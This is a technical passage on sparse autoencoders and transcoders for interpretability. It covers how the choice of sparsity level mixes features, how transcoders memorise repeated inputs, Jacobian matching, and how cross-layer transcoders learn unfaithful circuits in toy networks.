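The larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature had a firing probability of 0.345 and the rarest 0.05, and the true L0 was 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

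- At 11, the SAE recovered every feature.
- At 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.
- At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

The errors at 18 have a different cause from the errors at 5. When the sparsity limit is too weak, many dictionaries reconstruct the input well, and training can end at any of them.

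At an L0 of 5, a wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective than the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the correct dictionary by hand, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained one on 100,000 inputs. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. The correct dictionary does worse because it has to leave out about six of the eleven features active on a typical input. Features have a strength of about 1, so each omission adds a little under 1 to the error.

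### Why mixing lowers the error

The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* starts from a case with two features of strength 1 and an SAE that may use only one latent at a time. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The correct dictionary has no error when the first feature is alone. When both are present, it misses one of them and has an error of 1, so its average error is 0.4.

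Replacing the first latent with a mixture of 0.6 parts $f_1$ and 0.4 parts $f_2$, rescaled to unit length, raises the error from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature is alone but lowers it from 1 to 0.08 when both are present. The average error is 0.15, less than half that of the correct dictionary. A dictionary containing $f_1$ and the merged latent described in the previous section, which lies along the diagonal between the two features, would have zero error.

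A second theorem covers any number of features. Take the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is active, but latent $j$ misses the cut. On these inputs the tilted latent recovers a little of the missing feature. The error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$ there, while on all other inputs it rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The slope of the loss at the correct dictionary is therefore

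$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,],$$

which is negative whenever such inputs exist. They exist whenever some input has more active features than the limit allows. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum, which is why the run at 1.8 left it.

### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

Researchers who introduce a new kind of SAE usually train it at several values of L0 and plot the reconstruction error at each. They count the new method as an improvement if its curve lies below those of existing methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for their 50-feature data, with one curve for trained SAEs and one for the correct dictionary. At every L0 below 11, the correct dictionary had the higher error. A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods, and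 researchers would reject it.

This argument applies only below the true L0, which nobody knows for a language model. Reconstruction can also be misleading when L0 is not too low. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 were active on average. Many of the features were arranged in hierarchies, so that a specific feature such as "golden retriever" could be active only when a general one such as "dog" was. Several kinds of SAE were trained on this data, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45.

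Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input, learned the best features despite poor reconstruction. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved matching pursuit's reconstruction but worsened its feature recovery, evidently because it used the overlaps between directions to fit the data. Stronger correlations between features also improved reconstruction but made the latents slightly less accurate at detecting their features.

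### Too few latents

A dictionary with too few latents goes wrong in a similar way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. Ideally the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other. They call it feature hedging when the latent also takes on part of the other feature. Whether this happened depended on how the two features were related:

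| Relation between the features | What the latent represented | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The first feature only | None needed |
| Second occurs only with the first | The first plus part of the second | No cure |
| Positively correlated | The first plus part of the second | Cured it if the correlation was weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | The first minus part of the second | No cure |

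If the features are positively correlated, a mixed latent also fires when the second feature appears alone, and these extra activations increase the penalty. If the second feature never appears alone, there are no extra activations, and a negative component does not add any either.

With independent features, the second feature ended up in the bias, a constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The bias contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, exactly how often the feature occurred. This may explain why uncorrelated features did not mix in the five-feature test. The theorem applies to any two features that occur together, but it assumes an SAE without a bias. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so other latents help only if they predict when there is more or less of it than average. The bias would also explain the negative components, which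 the theorem does not explain because its slope always has the same sign.

Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss of a single latent as it turns from the first feature toward the second. In one case the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and both occur on 10%. If $\theta$ is the angle between the latent and the first feature, the expected reconstruction error is

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

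The correct latent, at $\theta = 0$, has an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, about 0.07, at an angle of 17 degrees. If both features occur together on 30% of inputs and the first occurs alone on 10%, the best angle is 40 degrees, almost halfway between the two features. Adding an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.1 changes these angles by less than a fifth of a degree.

In this setting, the reconstruction term causes the mixing. The latent mixes features even when the L1 penalty is zero, and a stronger penalty either has no effect or reduces the mixing. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features when they were positively or negatively correlated, even at the weak penalty that had allowed mixing before. If one feature occurs only with the other, adding a second latent leads to feature absorption instead.

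In the 50-feature experiment, by contrast, the sparsity limit was responsible for the errors. The dictionary had enough latents and only L0 was changed, yet the SAE learned the right features at an L0 of 11 and the wrong ones at 5. A limit that is too tight forces the SAE to leave out some active features, and the reconstruction term then rewards latents that include parts of them. Relaxing the limit fixes this kind of mixing, but not the kind caused by having too few latents. A dictionary for a language model may well have both problems.

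### Finding the right L0

If the wrong L0 mixes features, the dictionary should show signs of it. The August 2025 version of *Sparse but Wrong* checks for them with a decoder projection score. The score is the $n$th largest projection of the inputs onto the decoder directions, where $n$ is far larger than the number of latents that could plausibly be active. A latent ranked that low should be unrelated to the input, so its projection should be close to zero. The projection will be larger if many latents contain parts of common features.

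The 2026 version relies on a simpler measure, the average overlap between decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Perpendicular features have no overlap. If two latents both take on some of a third feature, in amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their overlap becomes $|\gamma_i\gamma_j|$. In the 50-feature data, this measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The argument assumes that the true features are perpendicular, or nearly so. If a model gives related concepts overlapping directions, the dictionary with the least overlap need not be the right one.

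Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that a search for the right L0 should start high. In each run, they gradually changed L0 during training to the correct value of 11. The run that started at 20 recovered the true features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, probably because the mixed dictionary had become a local minimum. Their automatic procedure for lowering L0 during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

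JumpReLU SAEs may need less help reaching the right L0. Their L0 depends on the penalty weight instead of being fixed in advance. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the artificial data with a range of penalty weights, L0 tended to settle near its true value. This may be because each feature in this data is either off, at strength 0, or on, at a strength near 1. Once a latent points in the right direction, any threshold between those values makes it fire on the same inputs, so moderate changes in the penalty have little effect. A language model may have no such gap, since its features may vary continuously in strength.

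### Tests on language models

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their scores with sparse probing results. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few latents. It works well if the dictionary has latents that correspond closely to the concept. The comparison used more than 100 probing tasks and BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models from Google and Meta.

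For layer 7 of the Llama model, the decoder projection score had a clear minimum near an L0 of 200. For layer 5 of Gemma, the score rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat above about 200, with its minimum somewhere in the flat region. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used the elbow of the curve, just before the sharp rise. In both models, probing performance peaked at about the same L0 as the elbow. For layer 12 of Gemma, the score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250.

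The agreement is encouraging, but locating an elbow takes some judgement, and the two measures of mixing do not fully agree. The overlap measure was lowest at a slightly lower L0 than the projection score. It also matched the results of one-latent probes more closely than those of 16-latent probes.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later examined how reliable such probes are. A suite of 113 probing datasets was the most reliable benchmark it tested. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times using five latents per probe, accuracy varied by only about 0.002. But the suite had trouble separating similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four close variants using 16 latents per probe, each of three training seeds gave a different winner. So the poor probing results at very low L0 are probably real, but the exact position of the peak is much less certain.

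Most open SAEs with a listed L0 on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. They may be right, but their estimate of the correct L0 comes from a few layers of two small models.

Measurements of hedging seem at first to suggest the opposite. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. In one SAE, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that shifted most along its direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used to link to style sheets.

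Hedging occurred at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents and was much greater at 4,096 or below. L0 mattered far less than size, although BatchTopK SAEs did hedge more when L0 was very low. This is weak evidence against the claim that a low L0 is harmful, because the measure detects hedging only if it involves features that the new latents represent. It would largely miss mixing between features that already had latents, which is what a low L0 caused in the artificial data.

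### Is there one true L0?

Even when the features are known, the right L0 depends on dictionary size. In the 50-feature data, an SAE with 25 latents has room for only the 25 most common features. About 7.6 of these are active on an average input, so the right L0 for this SAE is about 7.6 rather than 11. SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so no single L0 suits a given model at every dictionary size.

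On the SynthSAEBench data, the dictionaries had a quarter as many latents as features, and none recovered the features fully at any L0. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when the features were absent. An F1 score of 1 would mean every latent fires exactly when its feature is active. The best SAE scored about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged an L0 of 25 to be a good setting for most types of SAE on this data, although 34 features were active on average.

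An SAE can also fail at the right L0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four types of SAE recovered almost none of 3,200 true features, even with settings that matched the data. If around 200 features really are active at once in Gemma-2-2B, L1 methods at least may be unable to pick out exactly the right ones, even with the correct dictionary. The model has 2,304 dimensions, and for a dictionary of 32,000 latents, the limit for reliable selection with an L1 penalty is roughly 110 active latents.

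The same L0 may also be too high for some latents in a dictionary and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the projections of inputs onto decoder directions for SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, which suggests mixing throughout the dictionary. At 200 they were much closer to zero. At 750 most were closer still, but a separate group of large projections had appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner at 750 while others had begun to mix features.

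After training, a BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to every latent, while a JumpReLU SAE uses a separate learned threshold for each. That may be why JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the probing tasks at high L0. The JumpReLU thresholds also varied more across latents as L0 rose, as one would expect if different latents need different thresholds.

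## One-layer toy networks: transcoders that memorise repeated inputs

The synthetic data in the previous section involve no computation. To test whether a transcoder follows the right steps, researchers need a layer whose mechanism they already know. Olah used one of the simplest, a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input.

### The absolute-value layer

For every coordinate $i$, the layer computes

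$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each coordinate has two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and each neuron takes input from only one coordinate. Olah wrote this layer by hand instead of training it, so its mechanism is known. In the training inputs, each coordinate had a fixed probability of being drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and was otherwise zero.

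The transcoder learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons. Olah trained it with a tanh penalty because an ordinary L1 penalty does not discourage duplicates, and transcoders trained with L1 used their spare latents for duplicates.

### Adding a repeated input

Olah then replaced a fixed share of the training inputs with a single vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The true layer has no special treatment for $p$. Its first three positive neurons each output 1, as they would for any input with those values. The transcoder, however, learned a latent that adds

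$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. With $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the latent computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 on $p$ and 0 on any input where at most two of the three coordinates are nonzero. If each coordinate is nonzero on a tenth of the random inputs, the latent fires on about one in 48,000 of them.

In the case Olah examined most closely, $p$ made up 5% of the data, just enough for memorisation to appear. The latents for the first three coordinates remained, but their encoder directions had rotated so that these latents no longer fired on $p$. A simple way to get this effect is to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$ for the first coordinate and do the same for the other two. All three latents then output zero on $p$ and are still correct when a single coordinate is positive.

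These latents cause errors on other inputs. Given $(1, 1, 0)$, a transcoder with these latents outputs $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$. Given $(0, -1, 0)$, the latents for the first and third coordinates fire when they should be silent. Trained weights will be a better compromise than these, but silencing three latents on $p$ still makes the transcoder somewhat worse on other inputs.

The output on $p$ is exactly right. But a circuit traced on that input would have one node meaning "the input is $p$", whereas the true layer has three independent neurons.

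To measure memorisation, Olah took what each latent adds to the output on $p$ and compared its length along $p$ with its largest single coordinate:

$$m(f_i, p) = \text{ReLU}\Big( y|_{f_i}(p) \cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j \le 3}\; y|_{f_i}(p) \cdot e_j \Big).$$

Here $y|_{f_i}(p)$ is the latent's contribution, $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to unit length, and $e_j$ is the direction of coordinate $j$. A latent that writes $(1,1,1)$ scores $1.73 - 1 = 0.73$, and one that writes $(1,0,0)$ scores 0. Summing over all latents gives the transcoder's memorisation score, which Olah describes as a crude measure.

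### Why memorising pays

The datapoint feature reduces the sparsity penalty in the same way as a merged latent for two features. With decoder directions of unit length, the faithful transcoder needs three latents at strength 1 to output $(1,1,1)$, while a single latent along $p$ needs a strength of $\sqrt{3}$. The costs on $p$ are as follows, using for the tanh penalty the constant $c = 4$ that Anthropic recommended for its own dictionaries:

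| Penalty | Three separate latents | One latent along $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| tanh with $c = 4$ | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| L0 | 3 | 1 |

Penalties close to L0 therefore reward memorisation more than L1 does, and the gap widens with the number of coordinates. With ten coordinates, memorisation lowers L1 from 10 to 3.16 and L0 from 10 to 1.

Let $r$ be the share of training inputs that are $p$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Under L0, the datapoint feature saves 2 on each copy of $p$, so it lowers the average loss by $2\lambda r$. If the errors it causes on other inputs add $C$ to the average loss, the memorising transcoder wins when

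$$2\lambda r > C.$$

For a transcoder to memorise something that the layer has not, Olah says the training data must repeat an input and training must push for sparse activations. If either condition is missing, the left side of the inequality is zero. When he varied the amount of repetition and the sparsity pressure, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. This follows from the inequality as long as $C$ consists mainly of reconstruction error, which does not grow with $\lambda$. The inequality also assumes that the transcoder has a spare latent. A transcoder with only enough latents for the true neurons would have to stop representing one of them to memorise an input.

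This experiment isolates the effect of the sparsity penalty better than most, because the true mechanism is known and the transcoder can represent it exactly and learns it when no input repeats. For the same amount of repetition, a stronger penalty makes the wrong mechanism more common.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to language models. Olah's note is preliminary, and 5% is far more repetition than any single passage gets in ordinary training text. But the saving requires only features that often occur together in the same proportions, not exact copies, though Olah did not test this.

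Language models show hints of something similar. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that transcoders described addition with "lookup table" latents for individual cases, such as a 6 and a 9 giving a last digit of 5. Other research suggests that models represent numbers geometrically and do arithmetic through simple transformations. Lindsey and colleagues consider the lookup table accurate in a sense, but say it misses structure that the model uses.

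### Networks that memorise for themselves

A datapoint feature is correct if the model itself has memorised the input, as language models probably do with some texts. The term comes from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which studied memorisation in small networks trained to compress 10,000 rarely active features into as few as two numbers and then recover them. With few training examples, the networks gave each example its own direction and represented the individual features poorly. With many, they represented five of the features well and mostly ignored the rest.

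Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, extended this to repeated examples. In a training set of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times got its own direction and displaced one of the five ordinary features. Repeating an example two or three times made no difference.

These networks had no sparsity penalty. They memorised because they had too little room for all the features, and one example in 6,000 was enough for this to happen. So a datapoint feature in a language model's transcoder may accurately describe the model rather than result from the sparsity penalty, and determining which is true requires evidence about the model itself.

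### Matching the Jacobian

Repeating $p$ tells the transcoder what the layer outputs at one point, but nothing about how the output changes nearby. That information is in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives each output's response to a small change in each input. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the Jacobians of the true layer and of the example transcoder above are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

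Each output of the true layer depends only on its own input, but all three transcoder outputs depend equally on all three inputs because a single latent produces them. If we shrink the input from $p$ to $0.9p$, the true output falls to $0.9p$, but the transcoder's falls to $0.7p$.

Olah also gives a more general reason to compare Jacobians. A network's weights show its mechanism, but different weights can describe the same mechanism. For example, we can reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing the mechanism. Neither change affects the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of the outer products $d_i e_i^\top$ over the active neurons, where $e_i$ holds a neuron's input weights and $d_i$ its output weights. Jacobians computed on many inputs also show which neurons are active together.

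Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the difference,

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the example it is 6, even though the reconstruction error on $p$ is zero.

A single latent cannot reduce this penalty on $p$ below 2, because one active latent contributes a matrix of rank 1 and the true matrix has rank 3. Reaching that minimum requires $w = 1/3$ and $b = 0$, but the latent then fires whenever $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is positive, so it is no longer specific to $p$. A more selective latent needs a steeper slope, which increases the penalty. As Lindsey and colleagues note, the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed the number of active latents, so pressure for a low L0 also limits how well any transcoder can match the Jacobian.

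Computing full Jacobians during training would be very expensive. Gemma 3 4B carries 2,560 numbers per token, so each Jacobian of one of its MLPs has about 6.6 million entries. Olah avoids this by multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and comparing the results. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert_2^2 = \lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

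In the three-coordinate example, suppose each entry of $v$ is $1$ or $-1$ at random. The squared difference is 12 if all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, the same as the full penalty. Backpropagation can compute these products without forming the matrices.

In the toy network, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature. The latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so the transcoder was still not a perfect copy of the layer.

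### Getting around the Jacobian penalty

A transcoder could also lower the Jacobian penalty without learning the right mechanism. Research on adversarial attacks has a similar problem, called gradient masking, in which networks learn to manipulate their own gradients. Olah observed that a transcoder can create latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they add little to the L1 penalty, but they have a large effect on the Jacobian.

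For example, $\text{ReLU}(100z - 99.99)$ is only 0.01 at $z = 1$, yet its slope there is 100. Its L1 penalty is 0.01 and its L0 penalty is 1. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it is closer to L0, although with $c = 4$ it would be only 0.04 for this latent. He suggests also penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector whenever it is active. With a unit-length decoder, that penalty would be 100 for this latent.

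Even an exact match may be undesirable, because superposition adds interference to the Jacobian. Suppose the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When only that feature is active, the ten neurons still respond slightly to changes along the other features' directions. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones from this interference. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions.) A transcoder would need ten active latents to reproduce all ten values, and nine of those latents would describe interference.

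So researchers should want a closer match but not a perfect one, and nobody knows how close it should be. This also makes the measurements on language models hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a Jacobian cosine similarity of about 0.3 between a transcoder and an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, but the right target is probably somewhat below 1.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how widely a layer spreads its features. They took an MLP with 8,192 neurons, only eight of them active at a time, and trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 of the ordinary neurons accounted for 80% of the associated activity. Each ordinary neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. Features evidently do spread on the scale of Olah's illustration, which had ten neurons per feature.

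### A language model with known neurons

The sparse MLP came from a language model that Korznikov and colleagues built as a test for interpretability methods. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big),$$

so its output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues call these the value vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict where the neuron would fire, with an accuracy of 87%. For an ordinary model with the same language-modelling loss, the accuracy was 61%, and guessing would give 50%.

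The transcoder learned to imitate the middle layer's MLP, and the SAE learned to reconstruct that MLP's output. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same as the MLP. The score is the cosine similarity between each neuron's true value vector and the closest decoder direction, averaged over all neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. By a standard estimate, random directions would score about 0.24.

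Other sparsity settings gave the same ranking, as these averages over three training runs show:

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity | Transcoder error | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
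| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

Better reconstruction does not fully explain the transcoder's advantage. The Matryoshka transcoder had the same error as the TopK SAE with eight active latents, but its directions were closer to the true ones. Changing the sparsity limit had a smaller effect. For both methods, recovery was worse with a limit of four latents, half the true number, and slightly better with a limit of 16.

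Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a transcoder has to match a function, while an SAE only has to match an activation. An SAE can use any sparse code that adds up to the right output. A transcoder's latents must also respond to the right inputs, which rules out many of those codes. The gap is surprising at first because the transcoder seems to have the harder task, since the SAE is given the vector it has to reproduce.

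The SAE has its own disadvantage, however. It could use the true value vectors as its dictionary, but it must work out which eight are present from their sum, using one matrix multiplication. This limitation caused most of the disagreement between SAEs in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data. The transcoder with eight active latents has the same form as the MLP, so with the right weights it could copy the MLP exactly. Korznikov and colleagues answer that transcoders also did better than SAEs with other sparsity rules, which the MLP does not use. But those transcoders still compute their latents much as the MLP computes its neurons, with one multiplication followed by a selection. The transcoder's advantage may be smaller on ordinary MLPs, which need not be sparse.

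The transcoder was also far from recovering the true neurons. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, even though its error was only about 1% of the output's variance. Korznikov and colleagues say that a transcoder cannot learn convenient but unfaithful solutions, because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the whole range of inputs. Olah's transcoder did learn such a solution, for an input that never varied. Training a transcoder to match a function rules out a wrong mechanism only where the inputs vary enough for that mechanism to produce errors. Children's stories repeat many phrases, and an average over 8,192 neurons would hardly change if a few latents had memorised "Once upon a time".

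## A two-layer toy network: cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

The absolute-value layer computes its output in one step, so a transcoder could misrepresent that step but not the number of steps. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also misrepresent the number of steps, because a latent that reads at one layer can write directly to the MLP outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., ICML 2026) demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand.

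### The network

The network computes the Boolean function

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 for true or $-1$ for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. It has two MLP layers with a residual stream and no attention. Lange and colleagues set the weights themselves. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

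Neuron $e$ is 1 when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ is 1 in the opposite case, so $e+f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ XOR $b$ holds. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only when both XORs hold. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so the network has no superposition.

The function is true for the input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. Both $a-b-1$ and $d-c-1$ equal 1, while the other two sums are $-3$. So $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and $i = \text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. The function is false for $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ because $c$ and $d$ are equal. Only $e$ is 1, so $i = \text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. Of the 16 possible inputs, both XORs are true for four, exactly one is true for eight, and neither is true for four.

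The network needs the second step. If we remove the second-layer neuron, nothing writes to the direction of $i$, so the network outputs no answer. Cutting only the link between the layers is just as damaging, because without input from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, the second-layer neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ on every input, even though $a$ to $d$ still reach its layer. This cut is easy to make here because the intermediate values have their own directions.

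### What the transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues recorded the MLP inputs and outputs on all 16 inputs and trained a CLT on them, with 32 JumpReLU latents per layer. They standardised the activations so that errors in the two layers counted equally. The CLT's first-layer latents receive only $a$ to $d$ as input, and each has two decoders, one for each layer's output. Its second-layer latents also receive $e$ to $h$ but can write only to the second layer's output.

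With a strong enough sparsity penalty and enough latents, the CLT stopped using its second-layer latents and still reconstructed both layers perfectly. In the run that Lange and colleagues describe in detail, an average input activated about two latents, all in the first layer. Only eight of the 32 first-layer latents ever fired, and they worked as a lookup table. Four responded to the four input combinations that make the function true, and set the intermediate and final values directly. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

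The decoder weights onto $i$ were positive for the four true-case latents and negative for the rest. One latent fired on a true input, while two or three fired on a false input and the negative weights cancelled the positive ones. A circuit traced in this CLT would therefore show the inputs producing $e$ to $h$ and, separately, $i$, even though in the network the inputs affect $i$ only via $e$ to $h$.

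Lange and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which recovered the second step. The second-layer encoder put weight only on $e$ to $h$, and the second layer was active only on the true inputs. In a PLT, only second-layer latents can produce $i$, so they had to be active. The PLT could still have been unfaithful, since $a$ to $d$ remain in the residual stream and a second-layer latent could have read them directly.

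An intervention would expose the CLT's error. Suppose the input is again $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ and we set $e$ to 0 after the first layer. In the network, $i$ drops to $\text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$, but in the CLT it stays at 1 because the latent that writes it depends only on $a$ to $d$.

### Counting active latents

Lange and colleagues attribute the result to the sparsity penalty. Activating another latent increases the penalty substantially, but having an already active latent write to later layers as well adds very little. An early latent that can supply a later layer's output therefore makes a latent in that later layer unnecessary.

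A few dictionaries built by hand show how large the saving can be in this network. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 3 can recognise any single input $p$. If $x$ is the vector $(a,b,c,d)$, then $\text{JumpReLU}_3(p \cdot x)$ is 4 when $x = p$ and 0 on the other 15 inputs, where $p \cdot x$ is at most 2. So a dictionary can have one latent for each of the 12 inputs on which some neuron fires, and that latent can write all the right outputs for its input. The following dictionaries all reconstruct the network perfectly:

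| Dictionary | Active latents, both XORs true | Active latents, one XOR true | Active latents, neither true | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own five neurons | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table for the first layer, true second step | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table writing to both layers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

These counts are for raw outputs, where a silent neuron's value is zero. They are not directly comparable with the trained CLT's average of two, because standardising gives silent neurons a nonzero value that the CLT also has to reproduce.

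Memorising the inputs lowers the average from 1.25 to 1.00, and a PLT can do this too. Olah's datapoint feature made the same saving. Each of the 16 inputs makes up 6.25% of the training data, slightly more than the 5% at which Olah's transcoder began to memorise. Skipping the second step lowers the average further, to 0.75, and only a CLT can do that.

In this network, skipping the step lowers average L0 only if the CLT memorises inputs. A CLT could instead copy the four first-layer neurons and add four more first-layer latents that detect the true cases and write $i$. Its average L0 would be 1.25, the same as for the network's own neurons, because a true input would still need three active latents. Replacing a later latent with an early one lowers L0 only if the early latent is already active on the right inputs. A lookup table has such latents, and a language model's CLT might too if it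 has latents for very specific contexts.

### The price of an extra decoder

CLTs with a JumpReLU activation do not usually minimise L0 alone. Their penalty also depends on the length of the decoder vectors, so writing to more layers does cost something. The amount depends on how the penalty combines the lengths. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and use its length. If a latent has $N$ decoders of length 1, the joined vector has length

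$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}.$$

For four layers the length is 2. Four separate latents, each writing to one layer, would produce the same outputs with a total length of 4. The costs are as follows when every latent has an activation of 1:

| Sparsity cost | One latent writing to four layers | Four latents writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the decoder lengths | 4 | 4 |
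| Length of the joined decoder vector | 2 | 4 |
| tanh of the joined length, with $c = 4$ | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| L0 | 1 | 4 |

Under the tanh penalty, the square root understates the discount for a strongly active latent. The tanh is already nearly flat there, so three extra decoders raise the latent's penalty by less than 0.001. For weakly active latents, the tanh is nearly linear and the square root is about right.

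Small writes to other layers add even less to the penalty. Adding a decoder of length 0.1 to a latent with a single decoder of length 1 raises the sum of the lengths by 0.1, but raises the joined length only from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. In general, a small decoder of length $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ to the sum but only about $\varepsilon^2/2$ to the joined length. Training can therefore begin to use a new decoder with almost no increase in a penalty on the joined length, whereas a penalty on the sum discourages this from the start.

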